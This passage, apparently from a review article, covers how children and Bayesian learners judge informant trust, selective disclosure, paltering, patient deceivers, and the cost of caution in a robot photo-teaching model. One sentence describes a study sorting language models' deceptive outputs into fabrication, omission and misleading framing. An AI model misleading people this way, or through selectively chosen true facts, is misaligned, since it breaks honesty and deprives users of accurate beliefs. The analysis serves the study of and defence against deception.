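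Four-year-olds did better, but it isn't clear whether they counted mistakes or judged what proportion of the answers were right. The difference matters for informants who talk a lot. A parent who has made eight mistakes in thousands of sentences is a much better source than a stranger who has made two in four. Pasquini and colleagues propose a test with three speakers, who are right four times out of four, four times out of eight, and zero times out of four. A child who uses proportions should rank them in that order, while a child who counts mistakes should see no difference between the last two.

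Children don't seem to need to understand false beliefs to tell which speaker to trust. In their first experiment, Pasquini and colleagues showed children a crayon box with candles inside and asked what someone who hadn't opened it would expect to find. Eighteen children got every such question wrong. When one speaker was always right and the other always wrong, these children still favored the accurate one in 7 out of 10 answers on average. The researchers are cautious about this result because even the four-year-olds did no better than chance on the crayon box questions.

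### A familiar teacher who gets things wrong

The women in these films were strangers to the children, but in *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) replaced one of them with the child's own teacher. The other woman taught in another classroom or at another site, where she was the familiar teacher, so a preference for one woman's looks or manner couldn't explain the results.

At the start, the 61 children preferred their own teacher. Three-year-olds chose her 68% of the time, four-year-olds 64% and five-year-olds 78%. The two teachers then named four familiar objects, and one of them got every name wrong. When the child's own teacher had been right, three-year-olds accepted her names for new objects 61% of the time, four-year-olds 93% and five-year-olds 88%. When she had been wrong, three-year-olds accepted her names 57% of the time, four-year-olds 52% and five-year-olds 15%.

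The teacher's mistakes hardly affected the three-year-olds, cancelled the four-year-olds' preference for her and turned the five-year-olds against her. The younger children had noticed the mistakes, since every child in the study named all four familiar objects correctly, whatever the teachers said.

The five-year-olds' reaction to four wrong words was reasonable, even though a child's own teacher has probably been right thousands of times. A teacher who calls a spoon a duck almost certainly hasn't forgotten the word. She must be playing or misleading the child, and in either case it makes sense to ignore her for the moment.

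Corriveau and Harris asked the children whether the teacher had made one of her mistakes because she didn't know the word or because she was just pretending. Intent to mislead was not one of the choices. When a stranger had made the mistake, 80% of three- and four-year-olds and 70% of five-year-olds said that she didn't know the word. When it was their own teacher, only 50% to 60% said so. Children may be more inclined to think that a familiar person is pretending, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

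Some of the younger children also seemed to forget what their teacher had done. Right after she had named everything wrongly, three-year-olds were right 67% of the time when asked who had been accurate. When the experimenter asked again, after four new objects, they were right only 27% of the time, which is well below chance and means they were mostly saying that their teacher had done well. Corriveau and Harris think the children misremembered whatever clashed with what they already thought of her. Only ten three-year-olds were in this group, so the numbers are rough, but if the effect is real, it is a second reason trusted informants can make mistakes without losing children's trust.

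Accent affects children's trust much as familiarity does. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) found that children aged three to five at first preferred a speaker with a native accent to one with a foreign accent. After hearing one of the two misname familiar objects, four- and five-year-olds followed the accurate speaker whatever her accent, but three-year-olds did not. In a separate study, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that even three-year-olds still preferred an accurate speaker up to a week after learning who was accurate.

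### Following the majority

Children often can't check what anyone says, but they can see whether people agree. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed 32 three- and four-year-olds a film of four women and three strange objects. A voice asked for the "modi", and three women pointed to one object while the fourth pointed to another. Out of four such trials, three-year-olds sided with the majority 2.69 times on average and four-year-olds 2.81 times, compared with 1.33 expected by chance.

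Two members of the majority then left, and the remaining one disagreed with the dissenter about the names of new objects. The children favored the woman from the majority in about 7 of 11 answers, compared with the 5.5 expected by chance. Three fingers pointing at an object might have drawn the children's attention to it, so in a second experiment the researchers used a majority of two and had the dissenter point with both hands. The results were similar.

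The preference was modest, and the children could not tell from the films whether the people in the majority had reached their answers independently. But children do give some weight to how people know things. Aboody and colleagues cite experiments in which children sided with a dissenter who was better informed than the majority.

### Signs that someone knows

Aboody and colleagues also tested whether children use their judgements about knowledge without first being asked which puppet knows more. As in the experiment with the secret peek under the cups, one puppet named each animal before lifting the cup and the other named it afterwards. This time, the 32 children didn't know what was under the last cup, and one puppet said it was a bear while the other said it was a squirrel. 75% of the children believed the puppet that had spoken before looking.

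It is less clear whether children understand the limits of what an informant knows. In another version, the experimenter swapped the last animal while both puppets were away. Neither could know about the new animal, but 62.5% of children said that the puppet that had peeked would know. They took about two seconds longer to answer this question than to say who had peeked, perhaps because they doubted both answers. Another 64 children could tell one puppet about the new animal, and they showed no reliable preference. If they had thought that the peeking puppet already knew, they should have told the other one. But Aboody and colleagues point out that some children may have wanted to punish the peeker, so this result is inconclusive.

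Bernard and colleagues found that children also treat detail as a sign of knowledge. They asked 159 children aged four to ten which of two speakers knew more about imaginary things called dibleurs. Children tended to pick a speaker who said dibleurs were birds with a very long yellow beak over one who said only that they were birds. They also preferred the speaker who mentioned the long yellow beak to one who said dibleurs were birds with eyes and a beak, so they weren't just counting words.

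Relying on detail is sensible when speakers are honest. Bernard and colleagues argue that a detailed claim is also riskier for the speaker, because it can be wrong in more ways. However, that risk restrains speakers only when listeners can check the claim. The children knew nothing about dibleurs, so a liar who invented the yellow beak would have impressed them as much as an expert.

Children also rely on a speaker's confidence, which is just as easy to fake. Gelpí and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that even two-year-olds learn less readily from someone who shrugs or looks unsure. Five- and six-year-olds believe a confident speaker even about things nobody could know, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. Older children believe such speakers only about things a person could find out.

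### When there is only one informant

A child who prefers one of two speakers may still believe the other when that speaker is the only one present. Gelpí and colleagues' experiment with the music machine is useful here because each three-year-old heard from only one informant. After the informant recommended one of two blocks and left the room, a second adult tried both. For some children, the recommended block failed all six times and the other worked all six times. For others, the recommended block worked on two of six tries and the other on two of three.

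In a comparison group, 85% chose the recommended block before seeing this evidence, but only 19% of the children who saw the evidence chose it. The first adult then came back and said she knew which of two new blocks was better, and about 80% followed her advice. The children had rejected her claim about the first pair but still trusted her almost as much as before.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that three-year-olds stop trusting anyone who makes one mistake. One possible explanation is that a mistaken prediction about a machine seems more forgivable to them than calling a shoe a truck. Another is that three-year-olds prefer a speaker with a perfect record when they have one, and otherwise believe whoever is there. Gelpí and colleagues mention evidence for the second explanation in their review: young children may go on accepting what an inaccurate informant tells them when they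 have no other source. Being able to choose well between two informants does little to protect a child who has only one teacher.

Adults held an informant's misplaced confidence against them only when the recommended block never worked. When both blocks worked some of the time, adults treated an informant who had been sure about the same as one who had admitted to guessing. A bad adviser can therefore escape blame more easily when even good advice sometimes fails.

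### Informants who mean to deceive

Listeners need different defences against mistakes and lies. Epistemic vigilance is the set of capacities they use to filter out mistaken or manipulative information, and the ones that deal with lies seem to develop in stages. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of three- to five-year-olds. Children as young as three preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one, but they did not understand until four that what a liar told them was false. When the experimenters told children that a speaker intended to deceive them, they also began to recognize the lie at around four, and they kept getting better at it until about six.

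In the same research, a puppet introduced as a "big liar" misled three-year-olds but not most four-year-olds. Children are rarely told in advance that someone is a liar, and the experiment can't show whether they would notice the deception without being told.

The three-year-olds' preference for kind speakers does not require any understanding of lies, since children may just like kind people more. It is also a weak defence, because children judge helpfulness by signs such as pleasantness, which someone who wants to mislead them can easily imitate. Preschoolers give helpfulness so much weight that they even tend to trust an informant described to them as nice over one described as having the relevant knowledge.

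Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars*, suggest that preschoolers take a trusting stance that supports learning from speech. This idea would explain more than gullibility, since a child who expects communication to be honest would be slow to see both the danger in other people's lies and the use of lying. Poor self-control could produce some of the same failures, though, because a child who can't hold back an answer will struggle to lie or keep a secret.

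Three-year-olds can keep trusting an informant despite direct evidence that they shouldn't, as they did when one kept pointing to the empty cup. According to Gelpí and colleagues' review, three-year-olds often accept what someone tells them even when it conflicts with what they have seen, while four- and five-year-olds tend to rely on what they have seen. Most of the three-year-olds at the music machine, however, chose the block they had seen working. They may have found it easier to ignore the person who had misinformed them because they had watched several demonstrations or because she was no longer in the room.

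### How far the results carry over to real teachers

Most of these tasks make children choose between two answers, even if they trust both speakers or neither. The majority experiments offered a third object that nobody had pointed to, and about a quarter of the children chose it at some point, which a forced choice between two names would have hidden. Aboody and colleagues count the forced choice among the main limits of their work, and suggest also asking children how confident they are.

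Another worry is that children may treat studies with puppets or filmed strangers as a game. The evidence is mixed. Aboody and colleagues excluded 11 children from one experiment because the children told the puppets what was under the cups, which suggests that they took the puppets' ignorance seriously. But many children in Corriveau and Harris's study said that their teacher was just pretending. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that children see the errors as mere play, because children's preference for the accurate speaker can last a week.

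The speakers also rarely say more than a word or two. Corriveau and Kurkul (2015) find this focus on object names surprising, because preschoolers soon move on from asking mainly "what" questions. An object's name is also unusually easy to check, since almost any adult can confirm it. Bernard and colleagues list things that children hear at school, such as that a muscle the size of a fist pumps their blood, or that one of their distant ancestors was a fish. A child cannot independently check claims like these.

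Real informants are also less consistent than the ones in the films. Ronfard and Lane (2016) note that people are not uniformly reliable or unreliable, and that their reliability is likely to change over time. Pasquini and colleagues came closer to this by varying how often informants were accurate, but four answers in a few minutes can't show how a child would respond to someone who is dependable for a year and then begins to mislead.

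The biggest difference between the naming tasks and real deception is that the bad informants in the tasks make mistakes the child can recognize. Someone trying to mislead a child would have good reason to avoid such mistakes. In Corriveau and Harris's experiment, four-year-olds accepted their teacher's names for new objects about 63% of the time at first, and 93% of the time after she had correctly named a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. A deceiver could easily build trust the same way. Recognizable errors also make children more careful in general. Gelpí and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which four- to seven-year-olds who had encountered detectable falsehoods later checked more facts before accepting new claims. An informant who said nothing detectably false would give them no such reason to check.

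## How a teacher can mislead without saying anything false

A deceiver can avoid recognizable errors by making only true statements. Suppose someone shows photos to the robot on behalf of an owner who wants any cup. Four kinds of teacher could leave the robot with a false belief. They differ in what they know, what they want and whether the photo they show fits the goal.

| Teacher | Knows the goal? | What the teacher wants | Photo | Does it fit the goal? |
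|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | No, thinks it is "anything red" | To help | Red ball | No |
| Careless | Yes | To show something true, without considering what the robot will infer | Red cup, picked at random | Yes |
| Selective | Yes | To mislead | Red cup, picked because it is ambiguous | Yes |
| Lying | Yes | To mislead | Red ball | No |

The careless teacher is the literal teacher of the earlier equations. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) defines lying as sending a message that the sender knows is false, with the intent to deceive. Selective truth-telling, also called paltering, means misleading by choosing which true things to say or show. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients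 improved but leaves out that most did not.

The robot can't identify the teacher from the photo, since two of the four teachers show the red ball and the other two show the red cup. The same problem arises with language models. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts their deceptive outputs into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which covers true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. It considers separately whether the model was pursuing a goal, because a model can produce a one-sided summary with or without one.

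A teacher who sincerely repeats someone else's lie is harder to classify. She is mistaken rather than dishonest, because she believes what she says and wants to help. The learner can still trust her about things she has seen for herself.

Someone who tries to lie can also tell the truth by accident. Suppose a man wrongly believes that some treasure is under the oak, and tells his rival it is under the elm, where it really is. His statement is true, so he hasn't lied by Oey and colleagues' definition. But he tried to, and his next answer deserves no more trust than if he had succeeded. A rival who judges him only by whether the treasure was there will wrongly conclude that he is knowledgeable and that he is honest.

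Finally, a doctor who firmly believes in a drug may mention only the patients who improved. She is helpful in the sense used so far, because she wants her listeners to believe what she believes. If the drug doesn't work, she is mistaken and misleads them in the same way as a selective teacher, so one-sided evidence doesn't prove bad intent.

### A true photo that misleads

A hostile teacher whose owner wants any cup can truthfully show a photo of either the red cup or the blue cup. The blue cup would reveal the goal at once, so the teacher shows the red one. A pedagogical learner then gives "only a red cup" a probability of 5/7 and the real goal only 1/7. A second photo of the red cup lowers the probability of the real goal further. The table shows how far the robot's belief in the real goal falls from its initial 1/3, depending on what the robot assumes about the photos.

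| Assumption about the photos | Belief in "any cup" after one red cup photo | After two |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful teacher chose them | 1/7 | 1/27 |
| They are random draws from the true ones | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| A hostile teacher chose them | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The literal learner makes the same error more slowly, because it is also wrong about how the photos were chosen. Only the robot that expects a hostile teacher avoids it. That robot reasons that a hostile teacher would show the red cup whatever the goal was, so it learns nothing from the photo.

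Checking each photo for truth would not help, because the red cup does fit the goal. When the goal is "any cup", the hostile teacher always shows that photo, the careless teacher shows it half the time and the helpful teacher shows it a fifth of the time. The hostile teacher can be identified only by how often it shows the photo when a clearer one is available, which the robot can't tell from a single photo. The robot could notice the pattern over many lessons if it later found out what each goal had been. It can't do so during the lesson because it doesn't yet know the goal.

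News articles can mislead in the same way. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, had language models write positive and negative articles using facts selected from mainstream media reports, exaggerations or fabrications. In a randomized experiment, the fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts. Fact-checkers could therefore catch every fabrication and still miss articles that mislead just as effectively with selected facts.

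### Earning trust in order to betray it

A deceiver can also tell the truth for a while so that people will believe a later lie. The simple model of epistemic trust leaves a learner badly exposed to this. Take the earlier learner with 0.6 priors and four possible labels, who gives a new informant a 0.36 chance of being both knowledgeable and helpful. Three correct labels for familiar objects raise it to 0.98:

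0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24 × 1/64 + 0.16 × 1/64) ≈ 0.98

The last two terms in the denominator are for ignorant informants, who have a 1/64 chance of getting three labels right. There is no term for the knowing deceiver, because the model assumes that a knowing deceiver always mislabels, so one correct label rules that informant out.

If knowing deceivers label familiar objects correctly until the learner asks about something new, their prior of 0.24 stays in the denominator.

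| Correct labels so far | Knows and helps, if deceivers always mislabel | Knows and helps, if deceivers are patient | Patient deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Correct labels now make the learner more confident that the informant is knowledgeable, but not that the informant is a friend rather than a patient deceiver. The ratio of friends to patient deceivers stays at 3 to 2 however many correct labels the informant gives. Even if only one knowing deceiver in ten is patient, the probability that the informant is a knowledgeable friend can never rise above 15/16.

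Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that informants who always mean to mislead may sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive, and leave this for later work. Their full model gives each informant a personal rate of being helpful, which allows for someone who misleads occasionally. But this rate is the same for every question, so the model cannot represent a deceiver who tells the truth until an important question comes up.

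A deceiver gives up nothing by using this strategy when the learner already knows the early answers. The learner can make the strategy harder to use by asking informants questions whose answers it can check, without letting them know that it can. A deceiver who can't tell which false answers would be caught must either risk exposure or keep giving real help.

### How people choose what to say

In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) studied how people who want to hide the truth choose between misleading a listener and being uninformative. They first asked 96 psychology students to imagine seven awkward situations. In one, a man has won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. He could lie ("I didn't gamble"), say something uninformative ("there were a lot of people gambling") or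 mislead her with a true statement ("I won $2000 playing Poker"). Across the seven situations, the students told the full truth 37% of the time, misled 37% of the time, were uninformative 15% of the time and lied 10% of the time.

Misleading someone with a true statement has a drawback, because the statement also gives the listener information they can use. Ransom and colleagues measured this drawback with a treasure game. A pirate and an explorer see four maps, only one of them genuine. The pirate must give the explorer a hint by marking a few places where treasure really is buried. A misleading hint resembles one of the false maps, an uninformative hint fits all four equally well, and a helpful hint rules out every map but the true one.

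In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They chose a misleading hint less often the more maps it ruled out. The researchers also varied how many of the pirate's crew were deceivers, to make the explorer seem more or less suspicious, but this had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, they told 76 adults whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. Participants gave misleading hints, which rely on the explorer's trust, far more often when the explorer expected a teammate.

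Unlike in the gambling story, the uninformative hint was still the most popular overall in both experiments. One reason may be that the explorer can't ask a follow-up question, whereas a wife who asks about gambling and hears about dinner plans will ask again. The explorer was also imaginary, so the experiments show which hints people choose but not how well those hints work.

In Ransom and colleagues' model, a trusting receiver considers only whether the sender is helpful or careless, which may explain why a misleading hint can be so effective. A hint that seems to point clearly at one map looks carefully chosen, so the receiver decides that the sender is helpful and relies on the hint even more. A learner who allows for careless teachers but not hostile ones can therefore mistake a hostile teacher's care for goodwill.

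Liars face a different constraint, since the lie has to sound plausible. In Oey and colleagues' first experiment, 212 students played a game in which a sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts the report, the sender earns a point for each red marble reported. A sender caught lying loses five points. The students believed they were playing another person, but their opponent was a computer.

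Senders adjusted their lies to the proportion of red marbles in the box. Those who drew five red marbles and lied reported 4.80 on average when 20% of the marbles in the box were red, 5.48 when half were and 6.33 when 80% were. These averages come from fitted lines. The lowest is below the true number, five, perhaps because reporting even five red marbles from that box would have seemed suspicious. In a second experiment, with 258 students, the sender could see the whole box and the receiver only part of it. Senders tailored their lies to the part the receiver could see, even when they knew it was unrepresentative of the box.

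People also choose which facts to share when they have nothing personal to gain. In *Who Should Know What and Why?*, Ndiaye (2026) let 1,200 American adults decide whether to pass on verified immigration statistics to people with inaccurate beliefs. They shared the statistics more than 80% of the time, but were about 8 percentage points more likely to share one that suited their own politics. A difference that small would be hard to notice in one person, but it could add up for someone who gets most of their facts from people on one political side.

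### When weak evidence backfires

Listeners who know what a speaker wants can learn from what the speaker didn't show. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) describes a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The jurors may become more inclined to think the defendant innocent, because a prosecutor with a stronger case would have presented it.

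Their model changes one thing in the equation for a helpful teacher. The speaker chooses evidence d according to how much it would make a literal listener believe g, the conclusion the speaker wants, whether or not g is true:

P_speaker(d) ∝ P_literal(g | d)^β

The speaker can choose only from true evidence. Like the earlier α, β sets how strongly the speaker favors the best item. Barnett and colleagues call this way of choosing rhetorical sampling and add it to weak, strong and pedagogical sampling.

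The Stick Contest is a game invented to test the model. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more or less than five inches. Two contestants each show the judge one of the five sticks. One wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". The 723 participants first said which stick from a sample set they expected each contestant to show, and then acted as the judge.

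Suppose the contestant who wants the judge to answer "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If lengths are whole inches and equally likely, a judge who treats the stick as a random draw should put the chance that "longer" is correct at about 54%. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the others can be longer than six inches, and the chance drops to about 3%.

In the experiment, 67% of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick like this one, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7, where 50 was neutral. The other 33% averaged 50.1. This link between what people expected and how they judged is good evidence that the effect comes from reasoning about the speaker, but it isn't conclusive. Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations and did not manipulate them, so the two groups may have differed in other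 ways.

Even the suspicious group stopped far short of 3%. Some caution was reasonable, since they couldn't be sure a contestant would play perfectly. An honest speaker can also present a good case badly, and a listener who assumes rhetorical sampling will hold the weak evidence against the speaker.

Receivers in Oey and colleagues' study also took the sender's motive into account. When half the marbles in the box were red, they were most willing to accept a report of 3.61 red marbles if the sender profited from red, and 6.64 if the sender profited from blue.

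Fang and colleagues compare credulous listeners, who assume that the speaker means to inform, with vigilant listeners, who allow for an agenda. In their model, credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners learn more slowly, but because they consider what else the speaker could have said, they recover the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only want to persuade. The photo example shows the same trade-off. After one red cup photo, a robot that treats its teacher as equally likely to be helpful or hostile assigns "only a red cup" a probability of 5/11, compared with the trusting robot's 5/7. The lower probability makes the robot safer with a hostile teacher but slower to learn when the owner really does want only a red cup.

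### Can sceptical listeners force the truth out?

Economists have argued that scepticism can make even self-interested speakers disclose everything. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, trace the argument to papers that Milgrom and Grossman published in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it or say nothing, but can't lie. If every seller stayed silent, a buyer would guess the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving it. Silence then suggests a quality of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so a seller with a 3 speaks up as well. The average among silent sellers falls to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 speaks up too. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from speaking, so the buyer correctly concludes that silence means 1.

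This process is called unraveling, and it applies to vague statements too. A sceptical listener who hears that a student is "in the top ten" concludes that the student came tenth. The buyer's scepticism makes disclosure profitable, so even sellers who aren't honest by nature have a reason to disclose.

The argument requires a speaker who knows the truth, can prove it exactly without giving anything up, and cannot lie. The listener must know all this, know which way the speaker wants to sway them, and assume the worst about anything left unsaid. Some speakers must also gain from revealing the truth, as sellers of good products do. A teacher who always wants the learner to be wrong never gains from it. A sceptical robot facing that teacher keeps assigning each goal a probability of 1/3, so it isn't misled, but it learns nothing. The photos also fail the requirement of exact proof, since even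 a helpful teacher has no photo that proves the goal is "only a red cup".

Listeners often fail to be sceptical enough, and Hagenbach and Saucet show that this depends partly on what they would like to believe. In 2,000 games, a sender gave a receiver true but possibly vague information about a rank, and the receiver earned more for guessing it accurately. The rank was some receivers' own result in an IQ test, while for others it meant nothing. Receivers were less sceptical about their IQ rank than about a meaningless one when the sceptical conclusion was that they had done badly, but about equally sceptical when it was that they had done well. A vague statement is therefore most likely to mislead listeners who would rather not know the truth.

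When a speaker can show only part of the evidence, even perfect scepticism can't produce full disclosure. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this with 414 students. The sender sees whether an urn is red or yellow and draws some balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these percentages are reversed. The sender can show the receiver up to one ball in some versions and up to three in others, and the receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red. The higher the estimate, the more the sender earns, whatever the urn's actual colour.

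When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they hid about a third of them, so unraveling did not lead to full disclosure, which is a familiar result. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost always showed as many as the rules allowed, but they picked the best ones.

The receivers allowed for the sender's choice of ball, but not enough. When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, the receivers' average guess was 0.82, exactly what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender had picked an A from 50 balls, the average guess was 0.64. If all senders showed their best ball, it should have been about 0.50, because nearly every set of 50 balls contains an A whichever urn it comes from.

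In every version of the game, a minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. In the version where senders showed three of 50 balls, they made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. Because of them, even a highly selected message carried more information than the theory predicts. Receivers are therefore partly right to trust a little more than they should in theory, but they still guessed too high in every version.

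Compulsory disclosure is a common remedy for hidden evidence, as with restaurant hygiene grades, but requiring senders to show three balls would change almost nothing here, because senders with plenty of balls already show three. Farina and colleagues suggest asking for more evidence instead, which they describe as always good for the receiver, but their results only partly support this. With 10 balls drawn, raising the limit from one to three increased the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the true color from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 drawn, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference too small to be reliable, so three carefully chosen facts out of 50 can be as uninformative as one.

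The receivers in this experiment also knew how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas learners outside a laboratory rarely know how much evidence a teacher had to choose from. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who announces one experiment in public and can then run more in private and reveal only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many experiments the sender could run, and the sender would be tempted to pick among the results, the sender does worse than one who could commit to running only the public experiment. Learners can also suspect an honest teacher of selecting evidence, so honest teachers have a reason to show them everything they had to choose from.

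## What caution costs in learning speed

The robot and its photos are simple enough that we can calculate how much a learner gains by guarding against selective teachers and how much it loses by doing so when the teacher is helpful.

### Three learners and three teachers

Log loss is a standard measure of how good a belief turned out to be. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the right answer:

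loss = −ln P(true goal | photo)

A robot that gives the true goal a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 1/2, 1.95 at 1/7, and infinite at 0. Before it sees any photo, the robot gives each of the three goals a probability of 1/3, so its loss is 1.10. A lesson that leaves it with a higher loss has done harm.

A third learner, the sceptic, expects a hostile teacher. After seeing the photo of the red cup, the sceptic still gives each goal a probability of 1/3. Like the pedagogical and literal learners, the sceptic identifies the goal at once from the blue cup or the red ball, since each of those photos fits only one goal. The three learners can therefore differ only when shown the red cup.

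If the goal is "any cup" or "anything red", the helpful teacher shows the red cup 1/5 of the time, the literal teacher 1/2 of the time and the hostile teacher always. If the goal is "only a red cup", every teacher has to show it. With the three goals equally likely, the pedagogical learner's average loss with a helpful teacher is:

(1/5 × ln 7 + 1/5 × ln 7 + ln(7/5)) / 3 = (0.39 + 0.39 + 0.34) / 3 = 0.37

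Replacing 1/5 with 1/2 gives the loss with a literal teacher, and replacing it with 1 gives the loss with a hostile one. The other learners' losses are calculated in the same way from their own beliefs.

| Learner | Beliefs after the red cup (any cup, anything red, only a red cup) | Loss with a helpful teacher | With a literal teacher | With a hostile teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 1/7, 1/7, 5/7 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
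| Literal | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Sceptic | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.10 |

With each teacher, the learner that expects that teacher has the lowest loss, but some wrong expectations raise the loss more than others. The pedagogical learner's loss is 0.04 lower than the literal learner's with a helpful teacher and 0.25 higher with a hostile one. If every teacher is either helpful or hostile, the pedagogical learner has the lower average loss only when more than about 85% of teachers are helpful. If the unhelpful teachers are literal instead of hostile, 60% is enough. These percentages depend on the set of photos.

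### Trusting by degrees

A learner doesn't have to choose between full trust and none. Suppose it gives a probability t to the teacher being helpful and 1 − t to the teacher being hostile. If the goal is "any cup", it then expects to see the red cup with probability t/5 + (1 − t), or 1 − 4t/5. Bayes' rule gives:

P("only a red cup" | red cup photo) = 1 / (3 − 8t/5)

| t | Belief in "only a red cup" | Loss with a helpful teacher | Loss with a hostile teacher |
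|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.372 | 1.409 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.377 | 1.293 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.396 | 1.199 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.436 | 1.129 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.476 | 1.104 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.513 | 1.099 |

A little caution adds almost nothing to a learner's average log loss when the teacher is helpful. Lowering t from 1 to 0.9 raises the loss by less than 0.006 with a helpful teacher and reduces it by 0.116 with a hostile one, about twenty times as much. The increase is small because average log loss is lowest when the learner's model of the teacher is exactly right, and a smooth curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. Lowering t from 0.25 to 0 raises the loss by 0.037 with a helpful teacher and reduces it by only about 0.006 with a hostile one. The best value of t is the actual share of helpful teachers, which the learner has to estimate from what it can find out about their motives.

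The literal learner reacts to the red cup exactly as a learner with t = 5/8 would, because 1 − 4/5 × 5/8 = 1/2. Literal learning therefore has some distrust built in, but the amount depends on the number of available photos, not on anything about the teacher.

Caution slows learning more over a longer lesson. Suppose the goal is "only a red cup", and the same teacher shows the red cup repeatedly. The table gives the learner's belief in that goal.

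| Learner | 1 photo | 2 photos | 4 photos | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical (t = 1) | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Cautious (t = 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Evenly divided (t = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cautious learner starts faster than the literal one, but its confidence can never exceed 0.83, because a hostile teacher would also have shown the red cup every time. More photos of the same kind can't raise this limit, which is 1/(3 − 2t), so the learner would need evidence about the teacher to become more confident.

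In return, the cautious learner is harder to fool. If the true goal is "any cup" and a hostile teacher shows the red cup four times, the cautious learner gives the true goal a probability of about 1/12. The literal learner gives it 1/18, and the pedagogical learner 1/627.

### When both sides want the same thing

Most people who teach a robot want it to succeed, but they may not think about what it will infer from their actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot that doesn't know if a person is teaching deliberately is safer assuming that they are or that they aren't. Either assumption risks misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the teacher and how the teacher behaves.

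They consider any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, written U(person, robot). A chain of responses defines the players:

- H₀ is the literal person, who simply pursues the goal.
- R₀ is the literal robot, which responds to H₀ in the best possible way.
- H₁ is the pedagogical person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₁ is the pedagogical robot, which responds to H₁ in the best possible way.

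The theorem is a ranking of the four pairs:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows from a definition. The left-hand one holds because no robot does better with H₁ than R₁ does, the middle one because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the last because no robot does better with H₀ than R₀ does. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, as long as trying to teach doesn't make the result worse.

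The losses in the photo example follow this ranking, at 0.37, 0.42, 0.69 and 0.76. If the robot is wrong about the person, its loss is lower when it is literal (0.42) than when it is pedagogical (0.76). The literal robot's worst-case loss is also lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.76.

Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference with a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogical person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When a literal person takes the pavement, a pedagogical robot concludes too firmly that the grass is forbidden, though the person may have had no reason to avoid it. A literal robot watching a pedagogical person draws too weak a conclusion, which is usually easier to correct.

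### The same comparison with real people

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants just tried to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. This second group tended to walk over several safe colors or loop over safe tiles more than once.

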